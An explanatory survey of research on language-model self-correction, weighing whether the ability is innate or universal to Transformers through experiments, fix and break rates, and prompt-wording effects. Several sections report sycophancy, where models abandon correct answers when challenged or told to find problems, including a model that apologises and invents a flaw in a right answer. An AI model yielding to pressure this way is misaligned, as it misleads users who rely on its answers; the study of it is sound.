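# Do language models have an innate ability to correct themselves, and is it a universal property of Transformers?

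## What self-correction means, and what "innate" and "universal" would require

Self-correction is a language model's revision of its own output, while it is in use, to remove a mistake. Researchers disagree about how well it works and where it comes from. Some hold that models can do it without being trained to, and a few call the ability universal. Others report that models told to check their work often change correct answers to wrong ones, or that the skill comes from examples in the training text. Part of the disagreement is about terms. "Innate" can mean at least three things here and "universal" at least four, and evidence for one meaning may be irrelevant to another.

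### How a Transformer writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps:

P(x₁, …, x_N) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

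The Transformer is the neural network design behind most such models. At each position in the text, it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention layers bring in information from other positions. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that a causal mask stops each position from drawing on later ones. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into next-token probabilities.

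This loop never revises an earlier token. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, call the process "irrevocable". *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) illustrates the problem with a puzzle about a pencil that is $2 dearer than a pen, where buying both takes $2.50. The model must state the price of the pen first and explain afterwards. The right answer is 25 cents. A model that starts with the tempting "50 cents" may well reach 25 in its explanation, but the wrong figure remains in the text from which the model computes every later token.

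Researchers have built some models that can revise text they have already generated. *SequenceMatch* (2023) added a backspace action, which requires little extra computation because the stored computations for the shortened text remain valid. Gat and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to resample tokens within a small window of recent text, and measured relative gains of 5 to 10 percent on common benchmarks. *Reviser* (2026) describes models that can delete and insert tokens. In 3,000 continuations of web text, all but 15 of their 68,526 deletions removed the token written just before, which is closer to fixing a typo than to rethinking an argument. All of these models needed special training. Diffusion models such as LLaDA start from a fully masked text, fill it in over several passes, and can revise early tokens along the way. LLaDA is a Transformer without the causal mask,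 so the usual inability to revise earlier tokens is a limit of left-to-right generation rather than of Transformers in general.

An ordinary language model can correct itself only by writing more text. It can do this within the same output, as when it writes a wrong step and then "wait, that should be 12". It can also give a second answer after a review prompt, which is an instruction to check the first answer and answer again. In that case, the model receives the question, its first answer and the instruction as one input. An experimenter can repeat the cycle, though most tests stop after a round or two.

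### Kinds of model and sources of feedback

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to follow requests in conversation. A reasoning model has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful outputs), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. These chains contain many phrases like "wait" and "double check", and *SRPO* (2025) reports that such phrases become more common during reinforcement learning.

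However, counting reflections is a poor way to measure correction. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that training on more reflection mainly made the first answer in the chain more accurate and did little to help models fix wrong ones. The paper also describes training two models on solutions to 6,000 problems, varying how many of the solutions contained a reflection that turned a wrong answer into a right one. Solutions whose reflections only confirmed a right answer worked just as well as training data.

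The other distinction is where the information for a revision comes from. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for a model revising its answer with no outside information about whether it was right. Extrinsic self-correction uses a test result, a search engine, a person or another model. Only the intrinsic kind bears directly on an innate ability, but outside information can easily slip into experiments meant to test it. Some early experiments stopped the revision loop as soon as the answer matched the answer key, so the model could never change a right answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, adds that the first answer must be the best the model can give with the same information. If the review prompt explains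 the task better than the original prompt did, the gain comes from the explanation.

Huang and colleagues also ask why a model capable of intrinsic correction would not give the right answer the first time. One reply is that recognising an error may be easier than avoiding it, because the finished step can be inspected. Huang and colleagues argue instead that a well-trained model with a good prompt has already given its best response, so a review prompt adds no knowledge and may move the model away from a good answer. Measurements are needed to decide between these arguments.

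### Detecting, locating and repairing

A successful correction seems to involve detecting that something is wrong, locating the faulty step, and repairing it. Models can be good at one of these and bad at another.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first logical mistake in each. They then asked five models to name the faulty step or say there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9 percent of the time. When they told PaLM 2 where the mistake was in its own solutions and let it rewrite from that step, it corrected 43.9 percent of its wrong answers on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects. Rewriting from a randomly chosen step corrected 20.4 percent. Knowing the location therefore helped a good deal, but retrying from a random step accounted for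 nearly half of the apparent skill at repair.

These models date from 2023, but locating errors remained hard for a while afterward. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble doing so even when they could consult a correct solution.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separated the jobs on 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using each model's own wrong answers:

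| Model | Wrong answers | Detected as wrong | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with the model's own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired more errors than it detected. Presumably it often just solved the problem again and came out right, with no recognition of a mistake along the way. The detection figures need care too. Li put only wrong solutions to this test, so a model that answers "incorrect" to everything would score 100 percent. The hints came from the models' own guesses at the faulty step, which may be why they hurt two of the models while true locations had helped PaLM 2. (Li writes that hints hurt all three, but DeepSeek went from 5 repairs to 8, on a sample too small to carry much weight.)

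### The arithmetic of one revision

Whether a round of revision pays depends on three numbers. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers. Let f, the fix rate, be the share of wrong first answers that become right, and b, the break rate, the share of right first answers that become wrong. After revision the right answers consist of those that were right and survived, A(1 − b), plus those that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − A)f. Hence

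new accuracy = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)f

Subtracting A leaves a change of (1 − A)f − Ab. This is positive only if (1 − A)f > Ab, and dividing both sides by b(1 − A) gives the condition

f/b > A/(1 − A)

The right-hand side is the odds that a first answer is correct, and it rises steeply as A increases. Suppose a model has accuracy A = 0.90, break rate b = 0.05 and fix rate f = 0.30. Its fix rate is six times its break rate, but out of 1,000 questions it breaks 45 of the 900 it had right and fixes only 30 of the 100 it had wrong, so accuracy falls to 0.885. Accuracy would improve only if f exceeded 0.45. With the same break rate, a model that starts at 50 percent accuracy needs a fix rate just over 0.05, and one that starts at 95 percent needs more than 0.95. Above about 95.2 percent, no fix rate is high enough.

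*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives the same identity, and two of its cases illustrate it. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K had a fix rate of 35.0 percent and a break rate of 19.1 percent. Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had the same fix rate and a much lower break rate of 5.4 percent. The smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1, because the smaller began at 17 percent accuracy and the larger at 89. The change in accuracy alone therefore does not show whether a model can correct itself, or how well. Using the answer key to decide when to stop revising also inflates a method's results, because it sets the break rate b to zero, so accuracy cannot fall.

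The rates can also mislead because graders usually extract the final answer with a program and count an unreadable one as wrong. If the first answer ran out of space and the second did not, the change looks like a fix. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated such cases from those in which both answers were readable. In the 12 model-and-task combinations with a meaningful share of unreadable answers, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes in the answers did. Llama-3.1-8B's first accuracy of 17 percent on grade-school arithmetic is low enough for that model that something similar may have inflated its gain.

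### Three senses of "innate"

In the weakest sense of "innate", a base model has the ability before any training as an assistant. Evidence against this would be that base models do no better when faced with their own errors than when they answer afresh. Two papers offer some evidence for it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that even partly trained models correct some errors that experimenters had planted in the reasoning, and *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports spontaneous reflection in a pretrained model on about 0.6 percent of a set of mathematics problems. That rate is low, and a model can reflect on an error without correcting it.

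A stronger sense of "innate" is that the ability appears without any examples of correction in the training text. A base model's success at self-correction cannot establish this, because ordinary text contains people correcting themselves. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections, in which verification and backtracking were infrequent but present. A proper test needs a corpus known to be free of corrections. The claim fails if a model trained on that corpus corrects itself poorly while an otherwise identical model trained on corrections does well.

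Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran nearly this experiment with program-generated word problems. The results counted against the claim for repair but not for detection, since the models trained on flawless solutions carried internal signs of many of their own mistakes. One reservation is that the corrected solutions marked each retry with a special token, and a model that was not trained on that token has no agreed way to retract a step.

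In the strongest sense of "innate", self-correction is built into the architecture. This is literally false, because a Transformer with random weights writes gibberish. The defensible version is that the architecture leads a model to develop the ability whatever text it is trained on. It would be refuted by two models with the same architecture that differ in their ability to correct themselves because they were trained on different text.

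Gandhi and colleagues come close to such a pair. They trained copies of one base model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that was either rich in verification and backtracking or nearly free of them. They then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. The copy trained on the rich text kept verifying and backtracking and improved greatly, while the other hardly improved. The study measured these habits and puzzle scores, but not how often the models fixed their own errors, so the result is only suggestive about self-correction itself.

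*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses "innate" in another sense, to mean an ability that is robust and rests on sensitivity to moral content rather than on superficial associations between words. This definition concerns the depth of the skill, so a thoroughly trained-in ability could meet it, and being untrained would not be enough.

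### Four senses of "universal"

Theorists often ask whether some setting of a Transformer's weights can carry out self-correction. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, show by construction that a Transformer can refine its answers if its checks on them are relatively accurate. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) also studies what the architecture can express. Only a proof that no weights suffice could refute a claim of this kind, so failed experiments don't count against it. The claim also implies nothing about the weights that training finds. The 2024 result depends on relatively accurate checks, and Tyen and colleagues saw models fail at detecting errors.

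The claim that every trained model corrects itself is much bolder. One trained model that doesn't would refute it, but only if we agree on what counts as self-correction. Nearly any model would pass by luck if repairing one error were enough. If the standard is a net gain in accuracy, Zhang's results already refute the claim, because revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang also tried five wordings of the review prompt on 11 models with BoolQ, and the average change was negative for every one, which makes it harder to blame the wording.

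A universal claim can also be about tasks, meaning that a model able to correct itself on one task can do so on all of them. A counterexample would be a task on which a model that corrects itself well elsewhere gains no more from revising its answer than from trying again from scratch. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found the most consistent gains on tasks where answers are easy to verify, such as writing text that must obey explicit constraints, and less consistent gains elsewhere. Kamoi and colleagues had reached a similar view of the earlier literature. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) uses the word "universal" but makes the claim conditional on unbiased prompts and sampling without randomness.

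Finally, "a universal property of Transformers" may suggest that only Transformers have the ability. A single network of another design would refute this if it corrected its errors comparably well. One example would be a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Both networks would have to be trained on the same text, since a difference in their ability to correct errors could otherwise come from the training text rather than the design.

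## Asking a model to review its answer, and the claim of universal self-correction

The simplest test of self-correction is to ask a model to review its answer, then compare the second answer with the first. Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona points out in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, that people often solve problems this way, reviewing a first attempt and then revising it. Early results looked good. The inventors of RCI, one review method, reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and about 15 on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. On 3 October 2023, Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argued in a paper that such gains came from how researchers had run the tests.

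### The 2023 test

Huang and colleagues used the usual three steps. The model answered a question, was told to review its answer and write feedback, and then answered again with the feedback in its prompt. A typical review instruction was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The team allowed up to two reviews, so a question could take five calls to the model. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA, where an answer requires combining several facts. They tested the other models on random samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA.

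The last column below comes from runs that used the answer key to decide when to stop, as in the earlier papers. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two | Stopped by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
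| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without the answer key, no score improved. Some of the declines are too small to mean much. GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 84.0 to 83.0 percent, for example, is a difference of two questions out of 200. The weaker models' losses on CommonSenseQA are large enough to matter.

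The answer key also helps on multiple-choice questions by ruling out wrong options. After one wrong answer, four options remain, and after a second, three. Random guessing among the remaining options would find the right answer within two tries half the time (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3). That alone would lift GPT-3.5 from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 it reached, and GPT-4 from 82 to 91, well above its actual 85.5. The gain on this benchmark can therefore be explained without any self-correction.

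Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to models' inability to judge their own reasoning. The wrong options on CommonSenseQA are often loosely relevant, so a model told to find a problem with its correct answer can find one. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a thrust from a sharp sword would cause a puncture wound. When told to find problems with this answer, it said that fencers use blunted swords and changed its answer to "competition".

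Huang and colleagues also objected to the number of model calls that self-review requires. A reviewed answer takes at least three, and the same calls could instead be used for self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and takes the most common. They compared self-consistency with multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to GSM8K problems. A single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time. With six responses, debate reached 83.2 percent and self-consistency 85.3 percent. With nine, debate reached 83.0 percent and self-consistency 88.2 percent. They did not run the same comparison for a single model reviewing itself, but self-review could hardly have done better than self-consistency, since it lowered accuracy and self-consistency raised it.

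They also re-examined a writing task from Self-Refine, another review method. The model had to use 20 to 30 given words, but the instruction to use all of them was clear only in the feedback prompt, not in the original one. In their rerun, reviewing raised the share of words used from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8 percent of the words before review and 75.1 percent after.

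### Doubts about the wording

The instruction "Find problems with your answer" implies that there are problems. Huang and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested three other instructions on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. The most neutral was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." With it, GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5 to 91.0 percent on GSM8K, a loss of one question. Llama-2 fell from 64 to 24 percent on CommonSenseQA, barely better than chance. It did better with both of the more leading instructions, so bad wording can't fully explain its decline.

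For many models, though, wording matters a great deal. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, November 2023) describes 67,640 short conversations in which ten models answered a question and then faced a challenge. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" The second challenge supplies bad outside information, so this is not quite intrinsic self-correction. The milder challenges come closer, and they also lowered accuracy.

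When challenged, GPT-4 changed 30.3 percent of its wrong answers and 10.4 percent of its right ones, so it was about three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer. But 88.4 percent of its first answers were right, so to improve its accuracy it had to correct wrong answers at more than 7.6 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. All ten models lost accuracy on average, and Laban and colleagues concluded that sycophancy, the habit of giving way to the user, was "universal". Fine-tuning one model on artificial conversations of this kind cut its accuracy loss by 60 percent, which suggests that a model's response to a challenge depends heavily on its training.

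*Confidence Matters* (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2024) proposes a prompt that makes revision depend on the model's confidence in its answer, so that it is less likely to abandon a correct one. In one example, a model is asked how long 20 playlists of 300 songs last if each song is 10 hours long, and it correctly answers 60,000 hours. When told to find problems with that answer, it responds with an apology and the claim that the songs are not 10 hours long. Li and colleagues reported better self-correction with the confidence-based prompt. The method depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and models can be confident about wrong answers.

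### The claim of "universal" self-correction

The boldest reply came later in 2024, in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, by Dancheng Liu and colleagues. It concludes that language models have "universal" self-correction abilities, provided that the prompts are neutral and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, is zero.

Their argument starts from chain of thought. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering tends to do better, because each later token can draw on the reasoning. A review adds more text of the same kind. Write R₁ and A for the first rationale and answer, D for the verdict on that answer, R₂ for the rationale behind the verdict, and A′ for the final answer. Then the probability of the whole exchange, given the prompts, is

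P(R₁, A) · P(D, R₂ | R₁, A) · P(A′ | R₁, A, D, R₂)

The final answer depends on everything before it, so a good R₂ should help. The order within the middle step matters too. If the model states its verdict first, the rationale may only defend a guess. If the rationale comes first, the verdict can rest on it. Combining the two orders with first answers that do or do not include reasoning gives four cases, which the group tried with GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA:

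| First answer | Order of the review | Before | After | Net change, out of 1,221 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Verdict first | 75.92% | 76.00% | +1 |
| With reasoning | Rationale first | 75.92% | 76.49% | +7 |
| Without reasoning | Verdict first | 75.35% | 74.77% | −7 |
| Without reasoning | Rationale first | 75.35% | 75.92% | +7 |

The effects have the predicted signs but are tiny. GPT-3.5 also tended to give its verdict first, and the rationale-first prompt changed the order in only some responses. The last row raises another problem for the claim, because the review may help only by adding reasoning, without the model detecting a mistake. A model that answers without reasoning and then reviews its answer scores 75.92 percent, exactly what it scores when it reasons from the start. The group accepts this and describes self-correction as comparable to other prompting techniques.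 *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark of correction methods, likewise found plain chain of thought competitive with those methods.

The Buffalo group also tries to answer Huang's question about why a model able to correct itself doesn't give the right answer at once. Suppose a model "truly" knows the answer to a share λ of questions with k options each, and that generation randomly changes a share h of its answers. Its measured accuracy is then

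λ − hλ + h(1 − λ)/(k − 1)

The second term is the right answers lost, and the third is the wrong answers that happen to become right. The losses exceed the gains whenever λ is better than chance (λ > 1/k). With λ = 0.8, k = 5 and h = 0.1, accuracy drops to 72.5 percent.

That leaves room for improvement, but the proof doesn't show that reviewing the answer would improve it. Reviewing means generating more text, which could add random changes of its own. The group uses the same calculation to explain why leading prompts do harm. Only experiments can show whether reviewing removes more errors than it introduces.

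### Three sets of prompts

The Buffalo group compared three wordings of the review prompt. The first was the "find problems" version from Huang's tests. The second dropped the assumption of error and asked, "Do you think the question and answer pair above is correct?", then asked the model to locate any faulty logic. The third avoided the words "correct" and "incorrect" and read, "Please verify whether the response above provides the most appropriate answer to the question."

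Four models took the test at temperature zero. These are their average accuracies, in percent, over six benchmarks (five for Llama 3.1, which has no GSM8K result):

| Model | Before review | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84 | 69.07 | 73.50 | 75.93 |
| GPT-4 | 89.09 | 80.52 | 86.66 | 89.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 55.75 | 56.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 71.78 | 74.76 |

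The paper's strongest evidence is in the middle columns. GPT-4 lost more than 8 points with the old wording and Llama 3.1 lost more than 11, and the neutral wording removed those losses. Huang's numbers therefore reflect the effect of the prompt as well as the model's ability to review its own answers. Mistral is an exception, since it gained almost as much from the supposedly biased prompt as from the neutral one.

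The two papers' results support this, and they can be compared because both tested the same version of GPT-4-Turbo at temperature zero on CommonSenseQA. In Huang and colleagues' sample, accuracy fell from 84.0 percent to 74.5 after one review with a prompt that mentioned finding problems, but only to 81.5 when the prompt asked the model to verify its answer. In the Buffalo tests, accuracy fell from 84.11 percent to 73.55 with the "find problems" prompt and rose to 84.60 with the neutral one. The papers reach opposite conclusions, but their data agree rather well. How much accuracy this model loses depends on the prompt's wording, and with the best wording its accuracy stays about the same.

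The group's counts for GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark show why. The model began with 927 right answers and 294 wrong ones.

| Wording | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Find problems" | 32 | 149 | 10.9% | 16.1% |
| "Correct or incorrect" | 16 | 57 | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Neutral | 12 | 11 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

The neutral prompt made the model worse at fixing errors. It still came out ahead by a single question, because the model changed almost nothing, keeping the same option for 1,181 of 1,221 questions. The wording arguably even leans the other way, since it names only the favourable verdict. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, call the ability to keep right answers "confidence" and the ability to fix wrong ones "critique". On this benchmark, the neutral prompt improved GPT-3.5's confidence but reduced its critique,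 which is most of what self-correction ordinarily means.

Later work continues to find that the review prompt itself can mislead models. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2024) reports that reviewing made models waver on simple factual questions, in a study that included o1, an early reasoning model. One of its two remedies was to repeat the question, which fits the idea that the review instruction had pulled the model away from the question. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that wording also affects newer models. In its study of AI systems that judge the work of others, even a weak, hedged cue overturned correct verdicts. The cue sometimes corrected wrong verdicts too, in about a third of those cases by prompting a better investigation.

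### Temperature

The second condition for "universal" self-correction has less support. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model would give the verdict "yes" with probability α. At temperature T the probability becomes

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

If α is 0.7, the chance of "yes" is about 60 percent at temperature 2 and about 84 percent at temperature 0.5, and it approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero. The Buffalo group infers that a lower temperature means fewer wrong verdicts, but this follows only if the model favours the right verdict. If the model gives the wrong verdict a probability of 0.7, it will always choose that verdict at temperature zero.

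GPT-3.5 behaved as the group expected. When they kept its first answers fixed and raised only the temperature of the review, the change in accuracy went from +0.08 points at temperature 0 to −2.37 at temperature 1. But in the same test on 200 questions, GPT-4 gained between 3 and 4.5 points at every temperature from 0 to 1.2. The group thinks this is because GPT-4 writes its rationale first, after which giving the verdict is little more than copying. That's plausible, but it means that zero temperature isn't a general condition for self-correction.

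GPT-4's gain from review in this test only partly made up for an unusually poor first run. At temperature zero, 81 percent of its first answers were right, and review raised that to 84.5 percent. At temperature 0.3, 86.5 percent of its first answers were already right, and review did not raise that figure.

Temperature doesn't explain the 2023 results either. Huang's team ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 1, but GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature 0, and the latter two still became less accurate after reviewing their answers. In the Buffalo data, the "find problems" prompt lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA by 7.6 points at temperature 0 and 8.8 at temperature 1, a far smaller difference than the one made by changing the prompt's wording.

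### How much "universal" can mean here

With the neutral prompt, the average gains were 1.09 points for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4, 0.91 for Mistral and 0.97 for Llama 3.1. All four are positive, which is some evidence of a real effect. But *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* gives no error bars, and its repeated measurements differ by more than these gains. For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA with the "find problems" prompt at temperature zero, it reports a loss of 9.6 points in one result and 7.6 in another.

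The paper reports statistical significance for the averages, based on the number of changed answers, but the averages pool very different results. GPT-3.5's gain is 38 questions out of 3,498, and 16 of those come from the 100 questions in HotpotQA, where its accuracy rose from 31 to 47 percent. The "correct or incorrect" prompt produced nearly the same rise. The second answers may simply have been in a form that the grader accepted more often. On GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, which supply 2,540 of the questions, the net gain was five questions. A clearer report would give a paired test for each benchmark, comparing the number of wrong answers corrected with the number of right answers made wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports such a test for a 2.3-point gain on a different task.

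The largest gains in the paper are the least convincing. To study model size, the group tested three Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K. Before review, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 85.22 percent, the 7-billion model 83.55 and the 14-billion model 74.53. Larger models in a family normally do better on school arithmetic, so something probably went wrong with the larger models' first answers, perhaps in how the models formatted them or how the grader read them. The neutral review prompt raised the 14-billion model's score to 88.55 percent, and even the "find problems" prompt raised it to 86.2. The group tentatively interprets this as a sign that larger models are better at self-correction, but if almost any second prompt adds about a dozen points, a faulty first measurement is the more likely explanation.

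The four models in the main test are also all instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show whether a base model would do the same, and it provides no evidence about the stronger senses of "innate". The researchers suggest that differences in fine-tuning might explain why some models resist leading prompts better than others. The experiment included no architecture other than the Transformer, so "universal" in this paper can only mean that each model tested improved on average under the stated conditions. The paper doesn't claim that self-correction is a property of Transformers as such.

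Nobody else seems to have published that stronger claim either, though a few papers use similar wording. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that all the models it evaluated could correct planted errors. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "different model architectures" to mean language models and models that also take images. Wang and colleagues and *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* do address Transformers in general, but only what they could do with suitable weights.

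*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a Transformer that works through chains of equations in repeated passes. Once it had made enough passes to reach an equation, it did no further computation at that position, even if the result was wrong. The researchers attribute this to training on "perfect" data, which never required the model to revise a result, and they propose training on imperfect data to produce self-correction. That correction would happen inside the network rather than in written text, so the case is quite different from a chatbot reviewing its answer. It is still a counterexample to the idea that the Transformer design is enough by itself to produce self-correction.

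## Review prompts tested on more tasks and newer models

The tests of 2023 and 2024 relied mainly on school arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Review might help more when a model can check an answer more easily than find one. Researchers mostly at Bar-Ilan University tested this idea in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, published in June 2026. They chose tasks to fit three conditions that might favour revision: explicit constraints to check, complex reasoning to revisit, and a choice between strategies where a second opinion could help.

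### Constraints, reasoning and second opinions

The tests of explicit constraints used 234 SAT puzzles. A SAT puzzle lists clauses such as "x1 or not x4 or x7", and the goal is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical. The reasoning tests used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which has 23 kinds of problem with multiple-choice or short written answers, and 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The five models ran at temperature zero.

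The paper gives the share of all questions that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Dividing these by the wrong and right first answers gives the fix and break rates, shown here in percent as fix / break:

| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 / 6 | 15 / 24 | 12 / 35 | 10 / 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 / 0 | 14 / 24 | 20 / 38 | 12 / 77 |
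| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 / 1 | 22 / 7 | 11 / 8 | 17 / 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 / 1 | 24 / 25 | 27 / 23 | 19 / 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 25 / 3 | 16 / 27 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro in the first three columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last, because Google withdrew the newer model's preview partway through.)

The SAT results are far better than anything in the earlier tests. Mistral went from 35 to 65 percent correct and Gemini 3 Pro from 97 to 100, and the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. But the first prompt asked for a setting that satisfies every clause, while the review prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one and make sure it had assigned every variable. The Bar-Ilan group checked that the review added no new information about the puzzle, but did not control for the help this procedure gives. A fairer baseline would have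 put the same procedure in the first prompt.

All five models improved on the short-answer half of BBEH, by 1.4 to 11.7 points. On these questions, the first prompt told the model it was a "precise short-answer engine", and only the revision prompt asked for reasoning, so some of the gain may simply come from chain of thought. On the multiple-choice half, only DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite improved significantly, and Mistral and Claude got slightly worse.

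The HLE results look more like guessing again than correction. Claude changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones. Its second answer was right 23 percent of the time after a right first answer and 12 percent after a wrong one; pure guessing would make the two figures equal. Four of the five models began at 10 to 17 percent accuracy, which is what guessing among six to ten options would give, so they had few right answers to lose. The paper marks DeepSeek's rise from 13.5 to 20 percent as significant, but DeepSeek corrected 30 wrong answers and changed 17 right answers to wrong ones, and a two-sided test gives a probability of about 0.08 that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven.

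To see what distinguishes the tasks that benefit, the group had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, score each BBEH task for how much reasoning it needs and how easy its answers are to verify. A task's average gain had a rank correlation of 0.54 with its reasoning score and 0.65 with its verifiability score. Logic-grid puzzles gained the most, 16.2 points, and movie recommendation lost the most, 4.3 points. The pattern is loose, since the logic-grid puzzles scored only 36 out of 100 for verifiability, and a task about geometric shapes lost 2.1 points despite a reasoning score of 90.

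The evidence for second opinions is the weakest of the three. It comes from Wordle, Hangman and Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue and another guesses the words it refers to. Only 5 of the 15 combinations of model and game improved significantly. In Codenames, Claude replaced its clue in 98.7 percent of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. In Wordle, Mistral's score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though its recorded revision rate was 0.0 percent, so small differences between these scores can evidently arise without any revision.

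### Corrected answers and repaired formats

Some apparent gains come from answers that only became readable to the grading program. To measure how much, Chen and colleagues sorted questions by whether the program could read the first answer, the revised answer, both or neither. Questions where neither is readable count as wrong both times, so they cannot affect the change in accuracy. The rest of the change splits exactly into a content part and a format part:

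content = P(both readable, wrong → right) − P(both readable, right → wrong)

format = P(only the revised answer readable, and right) − P(only the first answer readable, and right)

The probabilities are shares of all the questions. Only the content part is clear evidence that the model changed its mind. The team tested four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and Gemma-4-12B, with the prompt "Review your reasoning above; fix errors if needed, else keep the answer." Here are some of the results, in percentage points, for MMLU and ARC, which are multiple-choice exams, and TriviaQA, which asks for short facts.

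| Model | Task | Total change | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | ARC | −4.0 | −4.7 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
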